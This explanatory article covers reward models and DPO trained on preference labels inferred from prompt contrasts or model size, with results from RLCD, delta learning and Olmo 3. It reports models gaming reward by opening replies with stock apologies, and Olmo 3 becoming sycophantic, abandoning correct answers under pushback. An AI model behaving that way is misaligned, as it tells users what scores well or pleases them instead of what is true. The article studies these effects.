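# Reward models trained on preference labels inferred from how responses were generated

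## What is a preference label inferred from how a response was generated?

Developers train AI assistants partly on preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same request, with a label that marks one as better. Usually a person or another AI model reads both responses and picks one. To infer the label instead, the developer generates the responses in two ways, one of which should produce a better response, and labels them based on how they were generated, without having a person or model read them.

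Suppose a developer sends a language model the request "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" twice. The first time, the developer adds a short note instructing the model to answer helpfully, and the model explains how to blot, rinse and soak the stain. The second time, the note instructs the model to be unhelpful, and the model replies that shirts are cheap. A script then removes both notes, stores the two answers with the original request and marks the first as better. Nobody has read either answer, so the script would have marked the first as better even if it had recommended undiluted bleach.

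Inferred labels are attractive mostly because they cost nothing beyond generating the two responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that getting the most out of human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

### Judged labels and the reward model

A label is judged if somebody or something compared the two responses. In the procedure Lambert describes, a labeller reads both and marks a point on a scale, perhaps with five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. Both responses can be wrong, in which case the label records only which was less bad. A label still counts as judged if a language model does the comparing instead of a person, which is known as AI feedback.

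From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, which gives any response a score. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the request and response into a single number. Nobody tells it what the number should be, since the data contain only winners and losers. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the missing link. It assumes that every item has a positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the score, the formula becomes

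P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

Suppose the reward model already scores the better answer two points higher. A correct label then gives a loss of 0.13 and barely changes the scores. A reversed label gives a loss of 2.13 and pushes the scores in the wrong direction about seven times as hard as the correct label pushes them in the right one. Many correct labels on similar pairs still outweigh one reversed label, but reversed labels become a problem when similar pairs are mislabeled in similar ways.

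Only differences between scores for answers to the same request matter. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same trained model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the request. A score of 4 for one answer about wine stains therefore means little until another answer to that request has a score too.

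The loss does not depend on where a label came from, so a developer can train on inferred labels without changing any code. If seven out of ten judges prefer response A, their disagreement limits A's lead under the Bradley–Terry model to a modest 0.85 points. Inferred labels, by contrast, contain no disagreement, because the response from the "helpful" prompt is always labeled as preferred, whether it is slightly better or much better.

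### From scores to a trained model

The developer next uses the reward model to train the language model, which in this role is called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the policy towards responses that score well. In the standard formulation, which Rafailov and colleagues set out, training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. In practice the developer subtracts β · (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each response y to request x, where π is the policy and π_ref the starting model. With β at 0.1, a response that has become a thousand times more likely since the start of training loses about 0.7 points.

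The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. A policy that drifts far enough will find responses that score highly for bad reasons, or will settle on a few high-scoring answers and repeat them. The penalty does not correct the scores, so if the reward model has learned a mistake about ordinary responses, the policy can learn the same mistake without drifting far.

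Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that best solves the penalised problem is the starting model reweighted by the reward,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

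Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But Z(x) depends only on the request, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an objective that contains only the probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the starting model. The developer can then train the policy directly on the pairs, without a scoring network or sampling during training.

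DPO still has a reward, implicit in the ratio of probabilities. It fits this reward to the same labels under the same assumption, so wrong labels affect it too. With DPO, though, the developer has no separate scorer to test before the policy changes.

### Ways of setting up the contrast

For language models, *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses contrasting prompts, as in the wine example. One version of the request (p+) encourages a quality, the other (p−) encourages its opposite, and the p+ response is labelled as better without any scoring. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses model size, labelling a larger model's response as better than that of a smaller model from the same family. The paper calls this rule noisy because the smaller model will sometimes write the better answer.

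Lambert describes a variant in which the inferred label is easy to check. The developer asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without the rule about the letter. The developer adds both poems to the data under the full request and marks the first as better. Anyone can verify whether a sentence starts with g, but there is no such test for helpfulness.

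Before this idea was applied to chatbots, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) used it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, calling their method D-REX. They trained an agent to copy a few mediocre demonstrations of a task, then deliberately made it worse by having it take a random action with probability ε instead of the one it had learned. Runs with less noise ranked above runs with more, and runs at the same noise level counted as ties. They then trained a reward function on those rankings with a Bradley–Terry-style pairwise loss and used it to train a new agent.

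The new agent beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, taking the best of three training runs for each. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the improvement was 418%. The agent fell short only on Pong, where it averaged −9.5 points against 14 for the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues also had a clear rival explanation to test, which few later set-ups have. Clumsy agents tend to die early, so the learned reward might amount to a bonus for staying alive. They trained a comparison agent on that bonus, one point per time step, and D-REX did better in every game except Pong.

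D-REX assumes that more noise means worse performance. Brown and colleagues plotted the true score, which games and simulators record, against the noise level and found a nearly steady decline on average. But each label compares two individual runs, which may not follow the average. The robot tasks used five runs at each of 20 evenly spaced noise levels. Neighbouring levels were only 0.05 apart, so a lucky noisy run could easily beat an unlucky cleaner one. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also objects that the decline may not be steady in more complex domains.

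Two further methods infer labels from how the responses were generated, then also use a judge. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) built ALMoST, a system that assumes that larger models shown more and better example conversations usually give better answers. They collected five responses to each of 10,000 requests. They ranked the response from a 30-billion-parameter model shown three carefully written examples highest, and the response from a 7-billion-parameter model shown one example lowest.

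Kim and colleagues admit that these assumptions are "often wrong" and report that the resulting noise made reward-model training unstable, so they applied two filters. One removed pairs based on stock phrases and length. The other kept a pair only if a second reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, agreed with the inferred label. About 13,000 pairs remained. Because the remaining labels depend partly on a model's evaluation of the responses, the success of ALMoST is weaker evidence than it may seem for labels assigned without evaluating them. The length rule discards a pair when the preferred response is both fairly short and no longer than the other response. This tilts the remaining data towards long preferred responses, although Kim and colleagues maintain that the rule avoids a length bias.

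*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) uses inferred labels to check a judge model's verdicts. A language model first answers an instruction normally, then writes a related but different instruction and a good answer to it. The second answer is labeled the worse response to the original instruction because, although well written, it addresses a different question. The judge compares the two answers up to 15 times, giving its reasons, and Wang and colleagues keep one of the judgments that match the inferred label. If none match, they drop the pair. Five rounds of training on such judgments raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 75.4% to 88.3%. Dropping pairs this way probably removes some of the worst labels, but it also removes pairs where the label was right and the judge was wrong.

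### What makes a label wrong

Whether a label is wrong depends on which quality is being compared. Suppose the "helpful" note produces a warm, detailed answer that ruins the shirt, while the "unhelpful" one produces a curt answer that happens to work. The label ranks the two answers correctly on friendliness but not on correctness. The label error rate is the share of pairs in which the response marked better is worse on the quality of interest, so measuring it requires choosing that quality first. Ties need a separate rule, since an inferred label will pick a winner between two equally good answers.

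Judged labels also contain errors, so they are not a gold standard for counting the errors in inferred labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error detector over public preference datasets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. It flagged 1.4% of one dataset and 48% of another, whose labels came from people. If 48% of those labels were wrong, they would be hardly more accurate than coin tosses, so the figure probably reflects the detector's limits as well as the labellers'.

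The distribution of label errors matters as much as their number. In the simplest case, errors are random, meaning every pair has the same probability of being mislabeled. For example, a bug in the developer's script might swap the two answers in one pair out of ten, regardless of what they contain. Random error weakens the training signal without biasing it. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that it preserves the expected ordering of the candidate models a learner chooses among, so the best one still looks best given enough data.

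Errors can also depend only on the true label. For example, a hurried judge who favours whichever answer appears first might err in 5% of the pairs where the first answer is better and in 20% of those where the second is. A noise transition matrix records these rates. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines each entry as the probability that true label i turns into recorded label j. The matrix is of little use for describing errors in inferred labels, because once the script shuffles the order of the two responses, the error rate is the same whichever position holds the better one. The matrix then looks the same as it would for random error, even if every mistake falls on one type of request.

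The chance of an error can also depend on what the responses contain. Pan and colleagues write it as ρ(x), the probability that the recorded preference differs from the true one given the text x. Suppose the "helpful" note makes answers longer. The extra length is welcome in an explanation of photosynthesis, but when the request is to name the capital of Australia, it mostly adds room for mistakes. The wrong labels are then concentrated on short factual questions, and nearly all of them favour the longer text. This error is systematic, and a reward model can learn it as though it were a real preference for length. The Bradley–Terry model does not correct for such a consistent bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a shift in judges' preferences from 50% to 53% on a pair of responses, which a reward model that fits the labels exactly will turn into a score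 difference of about 0.12.

The label-noise literature's names for these cases can mislead. In the terms of *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), the script bug produces noise "completely at random", the hurried judge produces noise "at random", and the case of the long answers is noise "not at random". In the paper's crowd-labelling example, a worker's careless slips are the first type and are probably easy to fix, while errors on examples that people find hard to classify are the last type and seem harder to fix.

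Errors in inferred labels almost inevitably depend on the content of the responses. If the errors were purely random, the response from the "helpful" prompt would be the worse one just as often when one answer is excellent and the other is nonsense as when the two are nearly equal, which is unlikely. Some of this dependence is harmless, because a wrong label on a near tie misstates very little. It does harm when the wrongly preferred responses share a feature, such as length or a cheerful opening, that the reward model can learn to reward in other responses.

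## How are such pairs built, and what has training on them achieved?

The wine-stain example follows reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), which researchers at Meta and the University of California introduced in 2023. RLCD trains a separate reward model on inferred labels, then uses that model to train a policy. Most later work with inferred labels skips the separate reward model, so RLCD is still important evidence about what such a model learns, despite its age.

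### RLCD step by step

Yang and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained only to continue text. They ran the procedure separately for three goals, with about 40,000 requests for each: harmless replies in conversations that often contained offensive text, helpful replies to people seeking information or advice, and good story outlines.

The first step is to write the contrasting prompts. Yang and colleagues used conversation transcripts in which a tag marks whose turn it is. For helpfulness, they added "(giving a helpful response)" to the tag that opens the assistant's final turn to make p+, and "(giving an unhelpful response)" to make p−. They also put the opposite description on the assistant's earlier turns to sharpen the contrast. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs of descriptions and drew one pair at random for each request. For outlines,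 they varied the opening words of the answer, using the phrase "some interesting twists and turns" in one version and "a very generic outline" in the other.

The untrained model then answers both versions, and a script marks the p+ answer as better. The developer trains a reward model on these pairs, starting from another copy of LLaMA-7B. Finally, the developer uses the reward model's scores as rewards in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

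Yang and colleagues still had to decide how long to run PPO and how strong to make the penalty. They did not want to rely on a stronger model for this, so they usually chose the settings that scored best according to RLCD's own reward model. A mistake in the reward model could therefore affect the choice of settings as well as the training. They also noticed that too many PPO steps made the answers worse, and ran at most 80.

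### Two rules for writing the prompts

Yang and colleagues give two rules for the prompts. The p+ prompt should be more likely than p− to produce the desired quality, and the two prompts should otherwise be as similar as possible, ideally differing only in a word, such as "harmless" versus "harmful". The second rule guards against artefacts, which are features other than the desired quality that reveal which prompt or model produced a text. If p+ were a long, formal paragraph and p− a short, casual one, the answers might differ in formality too, and the reward model would learn to reward formality.

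In practice, the researchers found that the second rule often mattered more, because the method amplified even small hints in the prompts. When the harmlessness prompts mentioned politeness, the trained model quickly learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" because this raised its reward, so the researchers removed many of those mentions.

Their 16 harmlessness pairs follow the second rule unevenly. "(ethical response)" and "(unethical and immoral response)" would match fairly well, but one actual pair contrasts "(politically correct response)" with "(racist, sexist, socially biased response)", which differ in length and specificity as well as meaning. Several descriptions also combine harmlessness with helpfulness. The two can conflict, as when someone asks how to break into a shed, and a single label doesn't show which one made an answer better.

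### Why the labels might be cleaner than a judge's

The main alternative was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judges which of two answers is better. Both answers come from the same prompt, so they are often about equally good, and the model has little basis for choosing between them.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted to make an insulting claim about somebody, and both RLAIF answers helped. LLaMA-7B, which judged the pair, gave one answer a 58% chance of being better, and about 60% of its other judgments were even less decisive. In the RLCD pair for the same conversation, one answer warned that the claim was probably false and could do serious harm, while the other told the user to go ahead.

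The drawback of this clarity is that RLCD produces fewer examples close to the boundary between the two classes, from which a classifier usually learns a lot. Yang and colleagues reply that close examples help only if their labels are right, which a weak judge cannot ensure. If they are correct, RLCD's advantage should shrink as the judge improves. RLCD would still have the practical advantage of not needing a judge to read both answers together, which takes extra computation and becomes harder when the answers are long.

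### How RLCD performed in 2023

To test this, Yang and colleagues generated pairs with LLaMA-7B and again with the larger LLaMA-30B. In the RLAIF runs, the same models also judged the pairs. The trained policy was always LLaMA-7B. For each comparison between methods, people rated 200 pairs of answers on an eight-point scale. Yang and colleagues converted these ratings so that the two methods' scores add up to nine, which makes 4.5 a tie. GPT-4 also picked a winner for 1,000 pairs.

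| RLCD against RLAIF | People, 7B data | People, 30B data | GPT-4 prefers RLCD, 7B data | GPT-4 prefers RLCD, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness requests | 4.64 to 4.36 | 4.50 to 4.50 | 71.0% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 4.51 to 4.49 | 85.4% | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 4.76 to 4.24 | 78.5% | 35.9% |

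RLCD clearly beat RLAIF when a 7B model generated the preference data, but it lost most of its lead when a 30B model did. People still rated RLCD equal or slightly better, while GPT-4 preferred RLAIF on helpfulness, by 52.2% to 47.8%, and on outlines, by 64.1% to 35.9%. With 1,000 comparisons, chance could easily explain the helpfulness result but not the outline result. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may disagree with people more often when the answers are this good.

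In a further test at 30B, the AI judge saw a few worked examples before giving its verdicts. GPT-4 again favored the policy trained with AI judging on harmlessness, rating it more harmless than RLCD's 57.9% of the time, but rated RLCD's policy more helpful 56.9% of the time. The policy trained with AI judging answered many different requests with nearly the same apology and offer to ask questions.

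Using a larger model to write the pairs did not always help RLCD. When people compared RLCD's outlines with those of the untrained LLaMA-7B, they gave RLCD's 6.02 out of nine when a 7B model had written the pairs and 5.03 when a 30B model had.

Context distillation trains the model to imitate the p+ answers and discards the p− answers. With 7B data, people preferred RLCD to context distillation on helpfulness by 5.73 to 3.27, so the contrast with bad answers probably helped beyond imitating good ones. On harmlessness, people saw no real difference (4.51 to 4.49), though GPT-4 preferred RLCD 69.7% of the time.

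RLAIF had also trained on a different form of label, the judge's probabilities (such as 58%), whereas RLCD's labels only mark which response wins. Yang and colleagues reran the 7B version of RLAIF with labels like RLCD's. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD at least 71% of the time in every test, so the form of the labels does not explain the result.

Neither LLaMA model had any training as an assistant, and both are far weaker judges than current models. The experiments show that inferred labels can beat a poor judge, but the 30B results give little reason to expect them to beat a good one.

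### How accurate were RLCD's reward models?

Yang and colleagues also tested the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness directly, on 2,000 human-labelled pairs. A reward model got a pair right if it gave the higher score to the answer people preferred.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLCD, 7B data | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| RLAIF, 7B data | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| RLCD, 30B data | 55.9% | 66.7% |
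| RLAIF, 30B data | 45.7% | 66.2% |

RLCD's reward models were only slightly better than guessing on harmlessness, and RLAIF's were worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may tend to pick the harmful one because the question contains the word "harmful". Both methods did better on helpfulness, and with data from the 30B model the gap between them was only half a point.

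A good policy is weak evidence that the reward model behind it ranks answers correctly. The reward model with 52.4% accuracy produced a policy that people found much more harmless than RLAIF's. The accuracy test uses other models' answers, while PPO uses the reward model to score the policy's own answers, so the reward model may rank other models' answers badly and still push the policy's answers in a useful direction. RLAIF's 30B reward model is a clearer case, since it agreed with people less than half the time on harmlessness, yet Yang and colleagues found that its policy avoided harmful replies reasonably well.

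### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues proposed delta learning, the rule that favours the larger model's answer, to test the broader idea that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than what it could write itself.

Geng and colleagues first tried this with the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, used an average of 5.9 headings before they trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered the average to 4.4, but training it on the preference raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings kept it close to the original, at 6.1.

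The model had learned to use more headings, and it used far more than the examples did. Extrapolating a difference between the preferred and rejected answers is useful if that difference is better reasoning, but the model could do the same with any other consistent difference.

The main experiment modified the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant. In the original recipe, strong models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, and every rejected answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Generating these answers took about 6% of the original computation, and no judge had to score them. The team then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 already trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

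| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B, relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B, labelled by size | 63.4 |

The last three results are too close to rank with confidence, but matching the original data at this cost is notable. The 3B model that wrote the preferred answers averaged 57.5, about the same as the model it helped improve. The recipe also improved another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its original judged data.

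Over a third of Tülu's improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares chat answers. Its score there rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Such judges can favour style over substance, but without this benchmark the average still rises from 61.7 to 66.1, the same average as with the original Tülu 3 data. Mathematics improved considerably, while one of the two programming scores fell slightly.

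### When a better answer teaches the wrong lesson

Geng and colleagues next tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. They had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's answers from one to five to measure the average quality gap between the models in each pairing. Larger gaps generally led to better results up to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off.

Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse than it was before training. As it trained on these pairs, the model became less likely to produce either answer in a pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than what the model can write, because DPO then teaches it to avoid good answers.

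Label errors might also contribute, since the 72B model's answer will often be no better than the 32B model's. But they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training on pairs that favor the 32B model's answer over the 14B model's did not push the score below its starting point.

Geng and colleagues also proved that delta learning can work for linear classifiers, a much simpler setting. A linear classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. The cosine of this angle is α, so a perfect classifier has α = 1. A student trained to prefer teacher c's labels over teacher r's moves towards c and away from r. The component of this movement along the true direction is proportional to α_c − α_r, so it is positive whenever c is more accurate than r, even if both are less accurate than the student.

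The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' mistakes, and it does harm if it reinforces mistakes that the student already makes. If s measures that overlap, the student can improve when

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · s,

where α_0 is the student's own cosine. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated sets of mistakes are nearly at right angles, so s is close to zero for most pairs of teachers. Training must still stop before the teachers' mistakes accumulate.

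The proof holds even if individual labels are wrong, as long as teacher c is right more often. It also assumes that the mistakes are unrelated, which is its weak point when applied to language models. These models learn from overlapping text and often from one another's answers, so a student and its teachers may well share mistakes.

Delta learning's benchmark scores are also limited evidence about reward models, because Geng and colleagues trained a policy directly and never built a separate scorer. A policy's improvement at mathematics does not show whether a reward model trained on the same pairs would rank two new answers correctly.

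### Adoption in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning on a large scale in its Olmo 3 models, which it released with their training data. It took preferred answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B (*Olmo 3*, 2025), a much wider gap in model size than in Geng and colleagues' main recipe.

The developers of Olmo 3 Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, built 200,000 such pairs. They had a practical reason to avoid a judge, because judging works best with answers from a varied pool of models and few openly available models showed their reasoning. Delta learning raised the average score of a 7B development version from 70.3 to 72.9. Training it to imitate the same preferred answers lowered the average to 64.5, even though the model that wrote them averaged 83.2. Delta learning did reduce accuracy in following precise instructions, from 79.7 to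 75.2.

Inferred and judged labels were compared directly on Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without lengthy reasoning. The 7B development version started at 51.9 and reached 57.6 with delta-learning pairs and 57.4 with the best GPT-judged pairs. The developers' first judged pairs drew on strong models and reached only 55.4, probably because the answers were too similar in quality. To reach 57.4, they had to make the judged pairs more like delta-learning pairs, by including answers from weak models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one.

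Combining the two kinds of pairs gave 60.4. *Olmo 3* concludes that the two kinds provide complementary signals, though about two-thirds of the improvement over delta learning alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

### Contrasting system prompts for training character

A method closer to RLCD has returned in character training, which gives an assistant a particular personality or set of values. The developer describes these in a written constitution. *Open Character Training* (2025) puts the constitution in a teacher model's system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) and uses the teacher's answers as the preferred ones. The student model answers the same requests without the constitution, and its answers become the rejected ones. DPO then trains the student on the pairs.

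Unlike RLCD, this method generates the rejected answer from an ordinary prompt, not one that asks for the opposite character, and it takes the two answers from different models. The teacher is GLM 4.5 Air, and the student is a smaller Llama, Qwen or Gemma model. The labels therefore reward the teacher's general ability and writing habits along with the intended character, the kind of mixture RLCD's second rule was meant to prevent.

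Similar contrasts can also be used without preference labels. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the teacher is a model with the constitution and the student is the same model without it. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on text that the student writes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) combines imitation of answers written under a constitution with reinforcement learning from a judge. The growing use of constitutions in training therefore does not mean that developers increasingly rely on inferred labels.

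### Later tests of the larger-model rule

Two studies from 2026 are less favourable to delta learning. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts from a judged preference dataset but replaced the answers with ones from a single larger and a single smaller model. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score across four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the replacement data lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several pairs of models.

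This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, and the reason is unclear. The size of the student does not seem to explain it, because Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is close in size to the models that Geng and colleagues improved, gained only 0.14 points from single pairs. Curci and colleagues blame artefacts. If one model writes every preferred answer, features of its writing predict the label whether or not they make an answer better. In one of their datasets, a simple classifier could perfectly separate preferred from rejected mathematics answers using only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs.

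They then drew answers from nine models and used benchmark scores to decide which of two models counted as better. The labels were still inferred, but the preferred answers no longer all shared one model's habits. Three of the four students improved more than with single pairs. Gemma2-2B, for example, gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82. All the gains were well below those from judged data.

The other study found a side effect of preference training in Olmo 3 itself. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7B Instruct model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then pushed back with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

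The delta-learning pairs caused most of the increase. Training on them alone raised the rate to 35%, while the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase. Qwen3-32B, the source of the preferred answers, gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

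Yet they found no examples in the data of an assistant abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs did not help. Reading the pairs one by one would not have revealed the problem, because training on the whole set could make the model give in even if each preferred answer was better than the rejected one.

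## How often is the inferred label wrong?

Measuring how often inferred labels are wrong requires comparing the responses themselves, and paying people to read thousands of pairs would use up much of the money that inferred labels save. Researchers have therefore used cheaper checks. Yang and colleagues compared RLCD's labels with the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences, and Geng and colleagues compared labels based on model size with GPT-4o's judgments. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also studied labels based on model size, but used questions with known answers.

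| Source | Label | Checked against | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Contrasting prompts, 7B data | Reward model trained on human labels | Harmlessness 54%, helpfulness 68% |
| Yang and colleagues | Contrasting prompts, 30B data | Same reward model | Harmlessness 60%, helpfulness 74% |
| Yang and colleagues | AI judge, 7B data | Same reward model | Harmlessness 44%, helpfulness 56% |
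| Yang and colleagues | AI judge, 30B data | Same reward model | Harmlessness 46%, helpfulness 66% |
| Geng and colleagues | Size, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | GPT-4o | 80.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Size, four pairs of search agents | Known answers | 84.5% to 89.1% of checkable pairs |
| Sun and colleagues | Size, three pairs of models on mathematics | Known answers | 66.3% to 66.8% of checkable pairs |

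The share of inferred labels found to be correct ranges from barely over half to almost 90%. These results aren't directly comparable because the checks differ in reliability and in the quality they measure. For example, known answers can be used to rank two responses only if exactly one is correct, which was true of just 17.6% to 23.6% of the pairs in each of Sun and colleagues' datasets.

### RLCD's labels

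Yang and colleagues took their requests from datasets that also contained human preferences, which they had left out of RLCD's training. They trained a separate LLaMA-7B reward model on these preferences and used it to score the pairs that RLCD and RLAIF had generated. They counted a label as right if the response it favoured also got the higher score.

RLCD's labels were more accurate than the AI judge's in all four comparisons, by 8 to 14 percentage points. Part of this lead could come from easier pairs, since RLCD's two responses usually differ more. To compare the labels on the same pairs, Yang and colleagues had LLaMA-7B relabel RLCD's pairs and trained another policy using the new labels. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained using the inferred labels at least 75% of the time on every measure, so the inferred labels were better at this model size. With LLaMA-30B as the judge, the results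 were mixed.

The 54% for harmlessness is still very low. A short note in brackets may often have no effect on an untrained 7B model's output, in which case the label is random. Some apparent errors may also be differences in definition. Yang and colleagues caution that the instructions given to the original data's human labellers may not match RLCD's prompts.

### How far apart the two prompts are

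Yang and colleagues also offer a simple model of where the errors come from. It treats quality as a single number. Responses to a given prompt vary around an average set by that prompt, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Let d be the distance between the averages for p+ and p−. The difference in quality between the two responses in a pair then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The label is right whenever this difference is positive, which happens with probability

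Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

An accuracy of 68% implies that d is about 0.66, which means that changing "unhelpful" to "helpful" improved the average response by only two-thirds of the standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. The 54% for harmlessness implies a d of 0.14, and the best result, 74%, implies 0.91. For 98% of labels to be right, d would have to be 3.

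In the same model, an AI judge compares two responses to one prompt and misjudges the quality of each by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 1. This judge picks the better response 75% of the time. Contrasting prompts would need a d of at least 0.95 to match it, which is more than any of the measured accuracies imply. If those accuracies are roughly right, RLCD did better than AI judging largely because the LLaMA judges were much less accurate than the judge in this model.

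Yang and colleagues focused on near ties because a larger d might just replace hard pairs with easy ones. They simulated 100 million pairs and kept those whose responses differed in quality by at most 0.2. With d at 3, the inferred label was right for 57.4% of these near ties, compared with 52.8% for the AI judge. They conclude that contrasting prompts can improve the labels on hard pairs too.

It may seem odd that accuracy falls from 98% to 57.4% when the prompts are so far apart. But a near tie at d = 3 occurs only when the good prompt has produced an unusually bad response, the bad prompt an unusually good one, or both. Once that has happened, either response could easily be slightly ahead. If the two responses differ in quality by x, the model implies that the label is right with probability

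σ(d · x),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. For a difference of 0.1 and a d of 3, this gives σ(0.3), or 57.4%.

RLCD seems to have achieved a contrast of d = 0.66. At that contrast, the formula implies that the label is right for only 51.6% of pairs that differ by 0.1, which is worse than the simulated judge. The label beats the judge on near ties only once d exceeds about 1.1. More worryingly, at d = 0.66 the label is right for only 66% of pairs that differ by a full standard deviation. Errors on near ties would do little harm, but a weak contrast also causes errors on pairs that differ clearly.

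This result assumes that the note shifts every response by the same amount on average. Suppose instead that the note works in 36% of pairs, where the response from p+ is always better, and has no effect in the other 64%. The accuracy is again 68%, but now every error is in that 64%. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

The reward model that checked RLCD's labels also made mistakes, so the labels could be better than 68%. Let t be the true accuracy of the labels, a the accuracy of the checker and m the share of pairs on which they agree. They agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

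m = t · a + (1 − t)(1 − a),

and solving for t gives

t = (m + a − 1) / (2a − 1).

With m at 0.68 and a at 0.75, the true accuracy would be 86%. The 75% is only a guess. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 7B model trained to predict preferences matched human labels on about 67% of harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, and a 0.5B model did so on about 63%. Those human labels contain errors too, so the models' true accuracy may be somewhat higher. The choice of a makes a large difference:

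| Measured agreement with RLCD's labels | True accuracy if the checker is 67% accurate | If 75% | If 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (harmlessness, 7B) | 62% | 58% | 56% |
| 60% (harmlessness, 30B) | 79% | 70% | 64% |
| 68% (helpfulness, 7B) | 103% | 86% | 76% |
| 74% (helpfulness, 30B) | 121% | 98% | 84% |

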